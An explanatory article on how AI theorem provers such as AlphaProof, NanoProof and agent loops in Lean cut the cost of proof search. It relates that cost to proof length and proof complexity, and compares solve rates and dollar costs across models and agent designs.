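# AI theorem provers and the cost of proof search: what the evidence shows, and what it says where short proofs may not exist

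## Search cost, proof length and checking cost

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that search for proofs of mathematical and logical statements. For decades people wrote the search rules by hand, but since about 2024 neural networks have guided much of the search. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, and a growing number of large language models write proofs that another program can check step by step, using a small fraction of the resources the search used to require. Other networks guide solvers for logical formulas and verifiers that test whether a neural network can ever produce a forbidden output.

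When an AI system finds a proof with little computation, it may have met fewer dead ends on the way to a proof that existed all along. Or it may have shown that long proofs are avoidable, which would be a much bigger result, because for some statements every proof may be too long to write down. Deciding which of these the evidence supports requires distinguishing the work of finding a proof from the length of the shortest proof that exists.

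### One inequality

A *proof system* is a fixed set of rules by which a computer can check any claimed proof in polynomial time, meaning that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow introduced the notion in the 1970s. In *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, Buss and Nordström (2019) also require that every true statement of the kind in question has a proof (completeness) and that no false one does (soundness). The definition allows a proof to be vastly longer than the statement it proves.

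*Proof length* is the number of symbols in a proof. *Checking cost* is the computation needed to confirm a finished proof, and *search cost* is all the computation spent to find it, failed attempts included. A program that outputs a proof has to write it, and each symbol takes at least one step, so

search cost ≥ length of the proof found ≥ length of the shortest proof.

*Search overhead* is the search cost divided by the length of the shortest proof. Suppose a statement's shortest proof has 1,000 symbols and a program spends a billion steps finding it. The overhead is a million, and better guidance could in principle remove nearly all of it. If the shortest proof instead has 10^30 symbols, even a program that never takes a wrong step still has to write 10^30 symbols.

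In practice, nobody knows the length of the shortest proof. A known proof gives only an upper bound on it, so dividing search cost by the known proof's length underestimates the overhead.

The length of the shortest proof also depends on the proof system. A formal proof is usually longer than the version a mathematician would write for colleagues, and the ratio of the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that this factor is very large for theorems in theoretical computer science. Better guidance within one system lowers only the left side of the inequality, since lowering the right side requires changing the system.

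### Lean

Most recent AI-written proofs are in Lean, a proof assistant. People or programs write proofs in Lean's programming language, and a small trusted program, the *kernel*, checks every step. Here is a complete theorem with its proof.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that, for any propositions p and q, given a proof h of "p and q", "q and p" holds. The second line is the proof, which pairs the second half of h with the first, in that order. The kernel mechanically confirms that this pair is a proof of "q and p", regardless of whether the argument is interesting.

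The Riemann hypothesis is at the other end of the scale. Its statement, which concerns the zeros of a certain function, takes one line of Lean. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's language model Claude. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the search took months of expert-guided work, and the proof runs to about 17 million lines. Checking it took much less time. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled the 175,187 files on a 20-core machine in 52 hours and 12 minutes, including the time to translate the source text as well as the kernel's own work. The proof's length is an upper bound on the length of the shortest Lean proof, but nobody has a useful lower bound.

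Schiller points out that even when the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement may not mean what people take it to mean, and the checking software may have a bug. The second worry became more pressing in 2026. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become good at finding bugs, and Lean's developers saw a short spike of them in the kernel and in other checkers. Breitner wrote a checker that has been formally proved correct, and the Lean community ran it on the Riemann proof. Independent checks of this kind are practical. The independent checker that Carneiro (2024) describes in *Lean4Lean* can verify the whole of Lean's main mathematical library and takes only 20 to 50 per cent longer than the original kernel.

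A Lean proof with a short text can still take a long time to check. Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, proved that no three consecutive whole numbers below 10^14 are all "powerful", meaning that every prime dividing the number divides it at least twice. The proof rests on 3,204 certificates, each proved by a single instruction that makes the kernel run a computation and confirm that the result is true. Checking them all took the kernel about 30 CPU-hours. In a separate proof that stops at 10^12, the first of 320 certificates took 3.8 seconds to check and the last more than four minutes, although the two covered about the same number of entries. Lean therefore fits the definition of a proof system only if the kernel's computation steps count towards the length of the proof.

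### A formula and its refutation

Much of what theorists can prove about proof length concerns a simpler setting. *SAT* is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula over true-or-false variables has a satisfying assignment, a choice of values that makes the whole formula true. Solvers take the formula as a list of *clauses*. Each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables (*literals*), and all the clauses have to hold at once. Take these four, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

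(x ∨ y), (x ∨ ¬y), (¬x ∨ z), (¬x ∨ ¬z).

If x is false, the first two clauses require y to be both true and false. If x is true, the last two require the same of z. So the formula is unsatisfiable. *Resolution* is a proof system that turns this reasoning into a single rule: from (A ∨ v) and (B ∨ ¬v), derive (A ∨ B). The rule is sound because A must hold if v is false, and B must hold if v is true. A proof of unsatisfiability, or *refutation*, ends when the rule yields the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

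| Line | Clause | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x ∨ y | given |
| 2 | x ∨ ¬y | given |
| 3 | ¬x ∨ z | given |
| 4 | ¬x ∨ ¬z | given |
| 5 | x | lines 1 and 2, resolved on y |
| 6 | ¬x | lines 3 and 4, resolved on z |
| 7 | empty clause | lines 5 and 6, resolved on x |

Theorists usually measure the length of a resolution proof by its number of clauses, seven here, which differs from the number of symbols by at most a factor of about the number of variables. Every unsatisfiable formula has a refutation. Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, describe a brute-force one, a full tree that covers every combination of values and has 2^(n+1) − 1 clauses for n variables. That is 15 clauses for three variables but about 4 × 10^90 for 300, so finding a proof in practice depends on whether a much shorter refutation exists.

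Most modern SAT solvers find refutations by *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for some variable, then propagates the consequences. Whenever all but one of a clause's literals are false, it sets the remaining one to true. If every literal in a clause becomes false, the solver has reached a conflict. It works back through the clauses responsible, resolves them into a new clause that rules out the bad combination, adds this learned clause to the formula and jumps back to an earlier point. On the formula above, it might guess that x is false. Line 1 then makes y true, line 2 becomes false, and resolving the two gives the learned clause "x". Now x is true without any guess, line 3 makes z true, and line 4 becomes false. Because this conflict doesn't depend on a guess, the formula is unsatisfiable.

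The run leaves a proof behind. The learned clauses, with the steps that produced them, make up a resolution refutation, in this case exactly the seven lines of the table. In general its size is at most polynomial in the number of clauses learned, Buss and Nordström explain, and so a basic CDCL solver cannot finish faster than the shortest resolution refutation allows. (Many solvers add preprocessing steps that go beyond resolution, and their proofs belong to a stronger system.)

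They also report that a CDCL solver finishes in time polynomial in the length of the shortest resolution refutation if it always makes the right decision, restarts often and never deletes a learned clause. In the construction behind this theorem, the solver reads the right decisions off the shortest refutation, which a real solver doesn't have. A neural network that picks decisions has to approximate them without that refutation.

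The inequality also holds for a solver that prints only "unsatisfiable". If a deterministic algorithm always answers correctly, the record of its run is a proof, since a checker can confirm it by repeating each step. The records of all such runs form a proof system. A faster algorithm for unsatisfiable formulas therefore gives shorter proofs, though perhaps in a new system.

### Networks that never misbehave

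Safety claims about neural networks have much the same structure. In the standard version, a user uses linear inequalities to describe a set of allowed inputs and a set of bad outputs, then asks whether any allowed input leads to a bad output. A "yes" is easy to check by running the offending input through the network, but a "no" covers infinitely many inputs and has no obvious short proof.

Sometimes a short proof still exists. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ask whether a toy network with two inputs, each between 1 and 2, can output −1 or less. It cannot, and a one-sentence proof covers every input: the output is a sum, with positive weights, of two quantities that are never negative.

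Larger networks are seldom so easy to verify. Their neurons are typically ReLUs, units that pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A verifier can therefore split the problem into cases according to whether a given neuron's input is positive or negative, and discard a case once simple arithmetic on bounds settles it (*branch and bound*). The finished proof is a tree of cases, and Isac and colleagues note that the search tree behind it can be exponentially large in the number of neurons. The proofs also contain intermediate facts that the final argument never uses. By removing these, the same researchers cut proof size by 37 to 82 per cent on average across their benchmarks, and checking time by 30 to 88 per cent.

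A general shortcut is unlikely. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with only four neurons per layer. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable witnesses, and NP-complete problems, such as SAT, are the hardest in it. Deciding the opposite claim, that every input is safe, is therefore as hard as deciding unsatisfiability, and is in the class coNP.

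### Three cases

For any true statement, there are three possibilities. For a family of formulas, a "short" proof is one whose length is polynomial in the length of the statement. That definition doesn't apply to a single theorem such as the Riemann hypothesis, where "short" can only mean short enough to write down and check.

A short proof may exist and be easy to find, as with the four-clause formula, the toy network and many industrial problems. Buss and Nordström describe SAT solvers that routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands or even millions of variables, often in close to linear time.

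A short proof may exist but be hard to find. Atserias and Müller proved that this happens for resolution unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. From any formula F with at most three literals per clause, they build a second formula G, which roughly states that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length. If F has a satisfying assignment, then G is false and has a short refutation, which goes through the supposed refutation of F line by line, uses the assignment to find a true literal in each line, and reaches the empty clause, which has no literals. If F has no satisfying assignment, every refutation of G is at least exponentially long. A program that could always find a resolution refutation in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one would therefore finish quickly on G only when F is satisfiable, so it could be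 used to solve SAT. This is a worst-case result, so a learned guide could still do well on the formulas people care about.

There may also be no short proof in the system used. Theorists have constructed families of formulas for which every resolution refutation is exponentially long, though some of these have short proofs in stronger systems. No one knows whether any proof system has a polynomially long refutation of every unsatisfiable formula. Cook and Reckhow proved that such a system exists if and only if NP equals coNP, as Krajíček (2019) explains in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*. He writes that most researchers think such a system unlikely. The safety question for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so if NP and coNP differ, then in every proof system some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

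A checked proof shows that its statement has a proof short enough to write down. However much easier AI makes it to find such proofs, each success concerns a statement that already had a manageable proof in that system. Failures are harder to interpret, because a program that reaches its search limit may have missed a short proof, or there may have been none to find. Ruling out a short proof requires a lower bound, which is a theorem that every proof of the statement in that system exceeds a certain length.

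## System reports: how learned provers cut the search in Lean

A Lean proof is usually a sequence of *tactics*, commands that settle the current goal or replace it with simpler ones. A prover can try an enormous number of tactics at each point, and most of them lead nowhere, so how much it has to search depends heavily on which ones it tries. AlphaProof learned which tactics to try from the proofs it had already found. In *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) modelled it on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

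### AlphaProof

The training needed far more problems than people had ever written in Lean, so DeepMind fine-tuned its language model Gemini to translate problems from ordinary mathematical language. The model turned about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. It wrote many different versions of each problem, as *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains. Some versions were bound to be wrong, but a mistranslated problem is usually still a precise statement, so AlphaProof could practise by trying to prove or disprove it. It spent half of its training attempts trying to disprove statements.

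The core of the system is a neural network with 3 billion parameters. DeepMind trained it first on 300 billion tokens (word fragments) and then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Each example pairs a proof state with the tactic a person used there. Given a new state, the network outputs six suggested tactics and an estimate of how much of the proof remains.

A tree search uses both outputs. DeepMind didn't release its code, but Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, rebuilt this type of prover at small scale and published all of it. One example is the theorem that n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0, for whole numbers from 0 up. A tactic that splits on whether each number is zero produces four goals. The prover needs only one tactic that works, but it must prove every goal that tactic produces, so the search tree alternates between choices of tactic and sets of goals.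 Once the prover has proved a goal, that goal stays proved, whatever happens with the other three.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, built another open system on AlphaProof's pattern and give the rule by which it decides where to look next. Each tactic tried so far gets the score

0.99^r + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where r is the estimated number of steps remaining after the tactic, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of visits to the current state, n is the number of visits to this branch, and c is a small factor that grows slowly with N. A branch that seems to need 10 more steps gets 0.90 from the first term, and one that seems to need 50 gets 0.61. The second term favours tactics that the network rated highly but the search has rarely explored. Where several goals all need proofs, the rule flips and the search goes to the one that looks hardest. If a state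 keeps attracting visits, the prover asks the network for new tactics, with a second batch after about 150 visits at Wang and colleagues' settings.

Every proof that Lean accepts becomes training data. The network learns to suggest the tactics that worked and to predict how far each state was from the end of the proof, and the improved network then guides the next round of search. AlphaProof concentrated on problems at the edge of its ability. It sampled these with a weight of 1, compared with 0.1 for problems it had not settled and 0.001 for those it proved reliably, according to the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper. A problem started with a budget of 250 simulations, each a single pass down the search tree. The budget grew by 17 per cent after every failure and reached its cap of 16,000 after 27 failures in a row.

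This kind of training rewards any proof the checker accepts, even a wrong one. NanoProof found 12 false proofs that an early version of its Lean interface accepted because the interface didn't run Lean's kernel on each step. Kripner and Straka fixed the flaw and now confirm every finished proof in Lean itself.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains on one problem at a time. It generates millions of variants of the problem, tries to prove them, and learns from the proofs it finds until it can prove the original. Hubert and colleagues call this *test-time reinforcement learning*. The system spends most of its computation on the variants. This helps because the network learns only from successful proofs, so proving an easier variant improves its suggestions even when every attempt at the original has failed.

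### The olympiad and the compute budgets

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. The AI systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). People first translated the problems into Lean by hand.

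The paper's supplement gives solve rates on two larger problem sets, one from past olympiads and one from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Its computing budgets are in TPU time, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. The first two budgets below are for tree search alone, and the last two are for test-time reinforcement learning.

| Subject | 2 TPU-minutes | 12 TPU-hours | 50 TPU-days | 500 TPU-days |
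| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
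| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |

Two minutes on one chip was enough for more than 40 per cent of the olympiad algebra problems. The largest budget is 360,000 times as big, and it less than doubled that share. Test-time reinforcement learning helped in nearly every subject, but the step from 12 TPU-hours to 50 TPU-days also multiplies the computation by 100. Since the table has no result for tree search alone at 50 TPU-days, it doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the budget. (The Putnam geometry row breaks the pattern. Its 39.5 per cent is identical to the number theory figure for the same budget, so it may be a copying error.)

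These budgets exclude training. Kripner and Straka collect the reported figures, which are 100,000 TPU-days for translating the problems and 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning. Together that equals the compute for test-time training on 360 problems at 500 TPU-days each. Whether to count training as part of the search compute depends on how many theorems the prover is used on. For three olympiad problems, training accounts for most of the total, but for a prover in daily use it would soon be a small share.

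Much weaker systems need much less computation. NanoProof solved 50.8 per cent of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark drawn largely from school competitions, at *pass@16* (up to 16 independent attempts per problem). The NanoProof paper estimates that AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much computation in total. That comparison favours NanoProof, because the estimate for AlphaProof includes 500 TPU-days of test-time training on each of the 244 test problems, and NanoProof learned from statements that another group had already translated. AlphaProof also solves nearly all of miniF2F. Still, solving half of this once-hard benchmark now takes only a few days on a handful of processors, including training.

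### Smaller trees and bigger steps

Solve rates give only indirect evidence about the search itself. Wang and colleagues measured the search directly, before and after they trained a network with 1.7 billion parameters through five stages of reinforcement learning. On 151 miniF2F problems that the network could solve at every stage they compared, the average search tree shrank from 2,368 nodes to 119, and the average proof from 21.7 steps to 5.2. Over the whole test set, the share of problems solved at pass@32 rose from 62.3 to 79.9 per cent.

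However, the median step grew from 19 characters to 66, and the median time Lean took to run one rose from 12 milliseconds to 43. Training penalized each step equally, regardless of its content, so the network learned to pack several operations into one. Multiplying the average number of steps by the median step length gives about 410 characters per proof before training and 340 after. This estimate is crude because it mixes averages with medians, but it suggests that the proofs got only a little shorter as text. By the same rough arithmetic, Lean's own work fell five- or sixfold, which is still large but much less than the twentyfold fall in nodes.

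AlphaProof's proofs are similar. It proved an olympiad inequality from 2020 with two tactics. The first applies a standard inequality between weighted averages, and the second calls `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for nonlinear inequalities, with a list of hints. `nlinarith` runs its own search, so the number of tactics can be a very poor measure of both how much computation the search takes and how long the proof that the kernel checks is.

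The suggested tactics seem to have provided most of the guidance in Wang and colleagues' system. When the researchers replaced the estimate of remaining difficulty with a constant, the prover solved 193 test problems instead of 195, and its proofs were about one step longer. A bigger search also helped little. The trained prover solved 188 problems with 512 simulations per attempt and 195 with 8,192.

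A learned prover's first proof can also be far longer than necessary. NanoProof once used 30 tactics to show that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) for complex numbers x. Kripner and Straka's simplifier, which deletes tactics one at a time and checks that the rest still works, cut the proof to three tactics. In a typical training run, the simplifier could shorten 59 per cent of proofs longer than one tactic.

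### Whole proofs and repairs

Tree search needs a lot of machinery to connect the network with Lean at every step. As language models got better at writing Lean, many developers turned to a simpler design, in which the model reads the theorem and writes a complete proof. If Lean rejects it, the model starts again from scratch. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − P)^n,

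where P is the chance for a single attempt. If P is 5 per cent, 64 attempts succeed 96 per cent of the time. If P is one in 10,000, they succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.

The weakness of independent attempts is that none benefits from the ones before it. Rute (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, called independent searches wasteful and pointed out that tree search at least shares the opening steps of a proof between attempts. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, tested independent attempts on 100 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean. Several general-purpose language models each solved only about 5 per cent of them in 20 attempts, and further attempts added very little.

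Requena and colleagues then put the models in an *agent loop*, a program that lets a language model write a proof, read Lean's error messages and try again until a proof passes or the budget runs out. They added one component at a time. The simplest, which showed the model its previous attempt and the errors in it, gave the largest gain. Memory gave the next largest, since a model that saw only its last attempt tended to repeat older mistakes. A model that kept its own notes proved 7 per cent more theorems than one shown its last five attempts, at a 20 per cent lower total cost. Tools for searching Mathlib helped less. With all of these components and up to 50 rounds per problem, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 54.7 per cent of the full PutnamBench in a single run. Requena and colleagues report that AlphaProof had reached 56 per cent after training specifically for Lean. Systems built on language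 models have since scored well above both.

Sampling and repair produce different candidate proofs. Fresh samples cluster around the approach the model is most likely to generate, and if that approach fails, so do most of the samples. A repair starts from an existing proof attempt and changes it where Lean reported an error. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) compared the text of sampled and repaired attempts on hard miniF2F problems and found that, for most of those problems, the two came from measurably different distributions.

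The main experiment used Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it to repair its own failed proofs. The model saw only the latest version of a proof and Lean's messages about it, which kept the input short even after many rounds. For each new attempt, a search program chose at random whether to start afresh or repair an earlier failure. In a run of 64 attempts, about five on average are fresh starts and the rest are repairs. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model, starting afresh each time, solved 41 of 660 PutnamBench problems, and the repairing model solved 104. A third version, trained on about twice as many examples but with no practice at repair, solved 44, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

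On PutnamBench, repairing failed proofs cut total output from 925 million tokens to 476 million, because a repair takes much less writing than a new proof and the reasoning that leads up to it. But the model also had to read the failed proofs, so its input rose from 54 million tokens to 510 million, and the overall total hardly changed. Li and colleagues count this as a large saving because generating tokens takes most of the computing time and reading them takes little. The gain is clearer per solved problem, where output fell from about 23 million tokens to under 5 million, and input and output together fell from about 24 million to 9.5 million.

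Repair helped much less where fresh sampling already worked. On miniF2F, random repair left the solve rate with 64 attempts unchanged at 84.4 per cent, while using a learned estimate to choose what to repair raised it to 86.9 per cent. In Li and colleagues' analysis, repair is worthwhile only if the chance of fixing a failed proof exceeds the chance of writing a correct one from scratch.

The model's success at fixing errors also depended on the type of error. On the hard miniF2F problems, it fixed 4 per cent of the errors in which Lean could not fill in a missing piece of information, 1.4 per cent of those in which the proof used an unknown name, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of those in which `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, failed to find a contradiction. An unknown name is a mistake in writing the Lean code, but a failed `linarith` often means that the inequality doesn't follow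 from the available facts, so the proof needs a new idea. Compiler messages therefore remove much of the extra work of writing in Lean, but less of the work that comes from the mathematics.

### Why long proofs need lemmas

As a rough model of how mistakes compound, suppose a proof has L steps and a prover gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole proof is then right with probability p^L, so the prover needs about p^(−L) attempts on average. For p = 0.9, that is about 8 attempts for 20 steps and 38,000 for 100 steps.

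Now suppose that the 100 steps divide into ten lemmas of ten steps, and that Lean can check each lemma separately. One lemma takes 0.9^(−10), or about 2.9, attempts. All ten take about 29, and each attempt is only a tenth as long. With k equal lemmas, the total number of steps the prover writes is

L × p^(−L/k).

If steps stand in for symbols, the second factor is the search overhead.

| Steps in the proof | Chance per step | Method | Attempts | Steps written | Overhead |
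| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.9 | whole proof | 8.2 | 165 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 0.9 | whole proof | 38,000 | 3.8 million | 38,000 |
| 100 | 0.9 | ten lemmas | 29 | 290 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 | whole proof | 2.7 | 270 | 2.7 |

Lemmas and better guidance have nearly the same effect in this model. Training raises p, while lemmas shorten the stretch over which errors accumulate. Repair acts somewhat like a lemma when it keeps the sound part of a failed proof. The model may also explain why larger budgets help only modestly, as they did for AlphaProof. At p = 0.9, ten times as many whole-proof attempts extend the reachable length by only 22 steps.

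Real proofs violate these assumptions in ways that can make the search easier or harder than the model implies. Many theorems have more than one proof, which makes the search easier. But the steps are not equally hard, and a prover that misses the key idea once will probably miss it again, which is why the success rates in Requena and colleagues' sampling experiment levelled off so early. Goals may also depend on each other. Kripner and Straka give the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 through an intermediate number m. This creates the goals 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5, and the prover cannot work on them independently until it has chosen m.

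The figure of 29 attempts rests on the most generous assumption, that the prover already knows the right lemmas. If only one proposed set of lemmas in 50 is right, and giving up on a bad set takes as many attempts as proving a good one, the 29 attempts become about 1,450. Deciding when to give up is therefore worth some effort. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes lemmas, uses its failed attempts to estimate the chance and cost of success on the next try, and then either continues or starts over with new lemmas. On part of PutnamBench, the agent cut costs by an average of 28.2 per cent compared with a fixed number of tries, with no loss in performance. Splitting problems up can also use many tokens. Hilbert, a prover that repeatedly breaks hard theorems into subgoals, does about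 as well on PutnamBench in one run as Requena and colleagues' simple loop, but they estimate that it uses at least a hundred times as many tokens. The two systems run on different language models, which may account for some of the difference.

A prover has hardly any alternative to lemmas for very long proofs. If a prover gets 99.99 per cent of lines right, it would need about 10^738 attempts to write a proof of 17 million lines in one go. That is about the length of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. With separately checked lemmas of 1,000 lines each, the prover would need about 1.1 attempts per lemma on average, so better guidance or shorter lemmas could save only about 0.1 attempts per 1,000 lines.

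## Controlled comparisons: the cost of a proved theorem

A solve rate gives little idea of the resources needed to find a proof, because the amount of work in one "attempt" varies between systems. On PutnamBench, one attempt by Goedel-Architect, a prover that plans its lemmas in advance, can include 16 revisions of the plan. One attempt by Requena and colleagues' agent loop can include 50 rounds of writing and checking. Both groups report their results as pass@1. To compare the systems fairly, researchers have to count the resources each one uses. The most detailed count is in *h1*, a Meta study by Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026).

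### From attempts to cost curves

Published costs often leave out failed searches. Moalla and colleagues give an example of how misleading this can be. Suppose a prover finds a proof for $1 on 80 per cent of problems and for $100 on another 10 per cent, and spends $100 on each of the rest without finding one. Its successful searches cost $12 on average. With failed searches included, the average cost is $20.80 per problem, or about $23 per proof.

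The study avoids this by giving every problem the same spending cap, B. It counts the problems solved within the cap, and computes the average cost as

(1/n) × Σ min(cᵢ, B),

where n is the number of problems and cᵢ is everything spent on problem i, whether or not a proof turned up. Raising B traces out a curve. Take four problems, three of which yield proofs after $1, $3 and $12, while the fourth is still unsolved at $20. With a cap of $5, the prover solves two problems for $14 in total. With a cap of $20, it solves three for $36, so the third proof added $22 to the bill.

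Comparing two such curves is informative if the runs behind them differ in only one thing, such as the model or the agent loop.

Moalla and colleagues estimated the cost of each run by recording the tokens it used and multiplying them by list prices. They would have preferred to count arithmetic operations, but model providers rarely publish enough information to do that. Providers charge separately for new input, cached input (text the model has already processed) and output, which can cost 100 times as much as cached input.

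### The same loop with different models

h1 is a simple agent loop. The model edits a Lean file, sees the compiler's response after every edit, and can search Mathlib or test fragments of code. When it submits a proof or runs out of turns, an external checker examines the file. If the check fails, a second prompt condenses the record into a summary, and the model carries on from the same file until it succeeds or the money runs out. Nothing in the loop prescribes a plan or a set of lemmas.

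On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 problems at $38 per problem, while Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81 at $113. GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens cost more, so it seems to have needed far fewer of them. At the list prices in the study, $113 buys roughly four to seven times as many Gemini tokens as $38 buys of GPT-5.6 Sol's. However, outsiders don't know how much computation each token takes.

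The same pattern appeared on 100 research conjectures that already had informal solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66 with a cost cap below $9, while Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a $25 cap to solve as many. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model with downloadable weights, matched AlphaProof's 50 solves with an estimated cap of under 30 cents.

Model choice also greatly affects cost in more routine work. *Numina Fuse* (2026) describes a test of several models in the same loop on 52 lemmas from finished Lean projects. The cost per solved lemma, counting failures, varied more than tenfold between models.

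### The same model with different loops

h1 solved 69 of 100 PutnamBench problems using Google's small Gemini 3 Flash, with a cap of $20 per problem. Requena and colleagues' loop, running the same model on the same problems, solved 18, all of which h1 also solved.

Most of the waste had little to do with mathematics. Requena and colleagues' older loop makes the model write a whole new proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 edits parts of the existing file. On the 51 problems that only h1 solved, the two loops called the model about equally often, but the older loop generated nearly ten times as much output. There, 42 per cent of Gemini's failed proofs stopped at an import of a library file that didn't exist. h1 loads all of Mathlib in advance, so this error cannot happen. On one problem from 1972, h1 proved the theorem for 15 cents, while the older loop used up its $20 on 287 checks,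 of which 175 failed on bad imports and 84 on syntax.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made the import error in only 0.6 per cent of its failed proofs, and it did better than Gemini 3 Flash in Requena and colleagues' loop. In h1, Gemini did better, with 69 solves to Opus's 61 at the same cap. A ranking of models by cost can therefore depend on the loop used to test them.

Reusing text also costs money. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) compares four loops on a single theorem, with the same model, prices and caps. The paper's own system, CoCo-Prover, found a proof for $2.36. Two other loops found proofs of similar size and structure for $8.67 and $10.74, and most of the extra money went to rereading an ever longer conversation. Requena and colleagues' loop kept its conversation short but spent $5.48 without finishing. h1 resets the conversation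 at intervals, and an intermediate interval worked best. Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 of the 100 problems when it summarized after every turn, 72 when it summarized every ten turns, and 60 when it summarized every 200.

CoCo-Prover's run also gives a rough estimate of search overhead. It generated 51,310 output tokens for a 191-line proof, or about 270 tokens per line. If a line of Lean takes around 20 tokens, the output was some 13 times as long as the finished proof. Better guidance could then reduce the output on that theorem by at most a factor of about 13, unless it also found a shorter proof.

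### Planning the lemmas in advance

Under a simple model of compounding errors, long proofs need lemmas. A system's designers can build in the division of a proof into lemmas or leave it to the language model. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes a system that builds it in. It starts with a *blueprint*, a graph of definitions and lemmas that leads up to the theorem, then alternates between proving the parts in Lean and revising the graph. For harder problems, it can begin from a proof in ordinary language.

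Goedel-Architect solved 75.6 per cent of PutnamBench at $0.44 per problem, using DeepSeek V4 Flash and one attempt per problem. h1 solved the same share with the same model at $0.46. At higher budgets, h1 solved 598 of the 672 problems at $1.08 each, and Goedel-Architect solved 597 at $1.47 in up to four attempts that started from informal proofs.

The second comparison is less well controlled. Moalla and colleagues list DeepSeek V4 Pro as an additional model in the Goedel-Architect runs. They also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on their own machines and had to estimate how much of its input a provider would have billed at the cached rate. Under those conditions, a difference of 39 cents is too small to show much. Still, the blueprint gave no visible saving. Planning had looked far more valuable in the Goedel-Architect study than it does next to h1, because that study's simple baseline solved only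 54.5 per cent of a 200-problem sample in 32 attempts.

The opposite happened with one theorem about permutation groups. MerLean, a system that recursively splits theorems into smaller ones, proved it with Claude Opus 4.7 in a little over three hours, using a tree of 32 parts. Eleven h1 attempts with the same model failed after a combined 255 hours and $6,000. GPT-5.6 Sol later proved the theorem in h1 without a prescribed plan. The lemmas may still have been essential, and the newer model may have found them itself.

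### Longer thought, longer attempts and more attempts

Users can set how much a language model reasons before it acts. On the 100 PutnamBench problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 at low reasoning effort, at an average cost of $20.63 per problem, and 99 at high effort, at an average of $5.34. At high effort, the model spent more on each step but needed far fewer rounds of compiling and repair.

Raising a model's effort setting wastes money if the model would have succeeded anyway. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten fairly easy theorems about programs to nine models at five effort settings. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all ten at every setting, while its cost per proof rose from $1.20 to $3.57. The small Claude Haiku 5.5 did need higher effort on ten harder theorems. At its lowest setting it stopped without a proof within about two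 minutes on each, for 15 cents in total. At its highest it proved all ten for $34.64.

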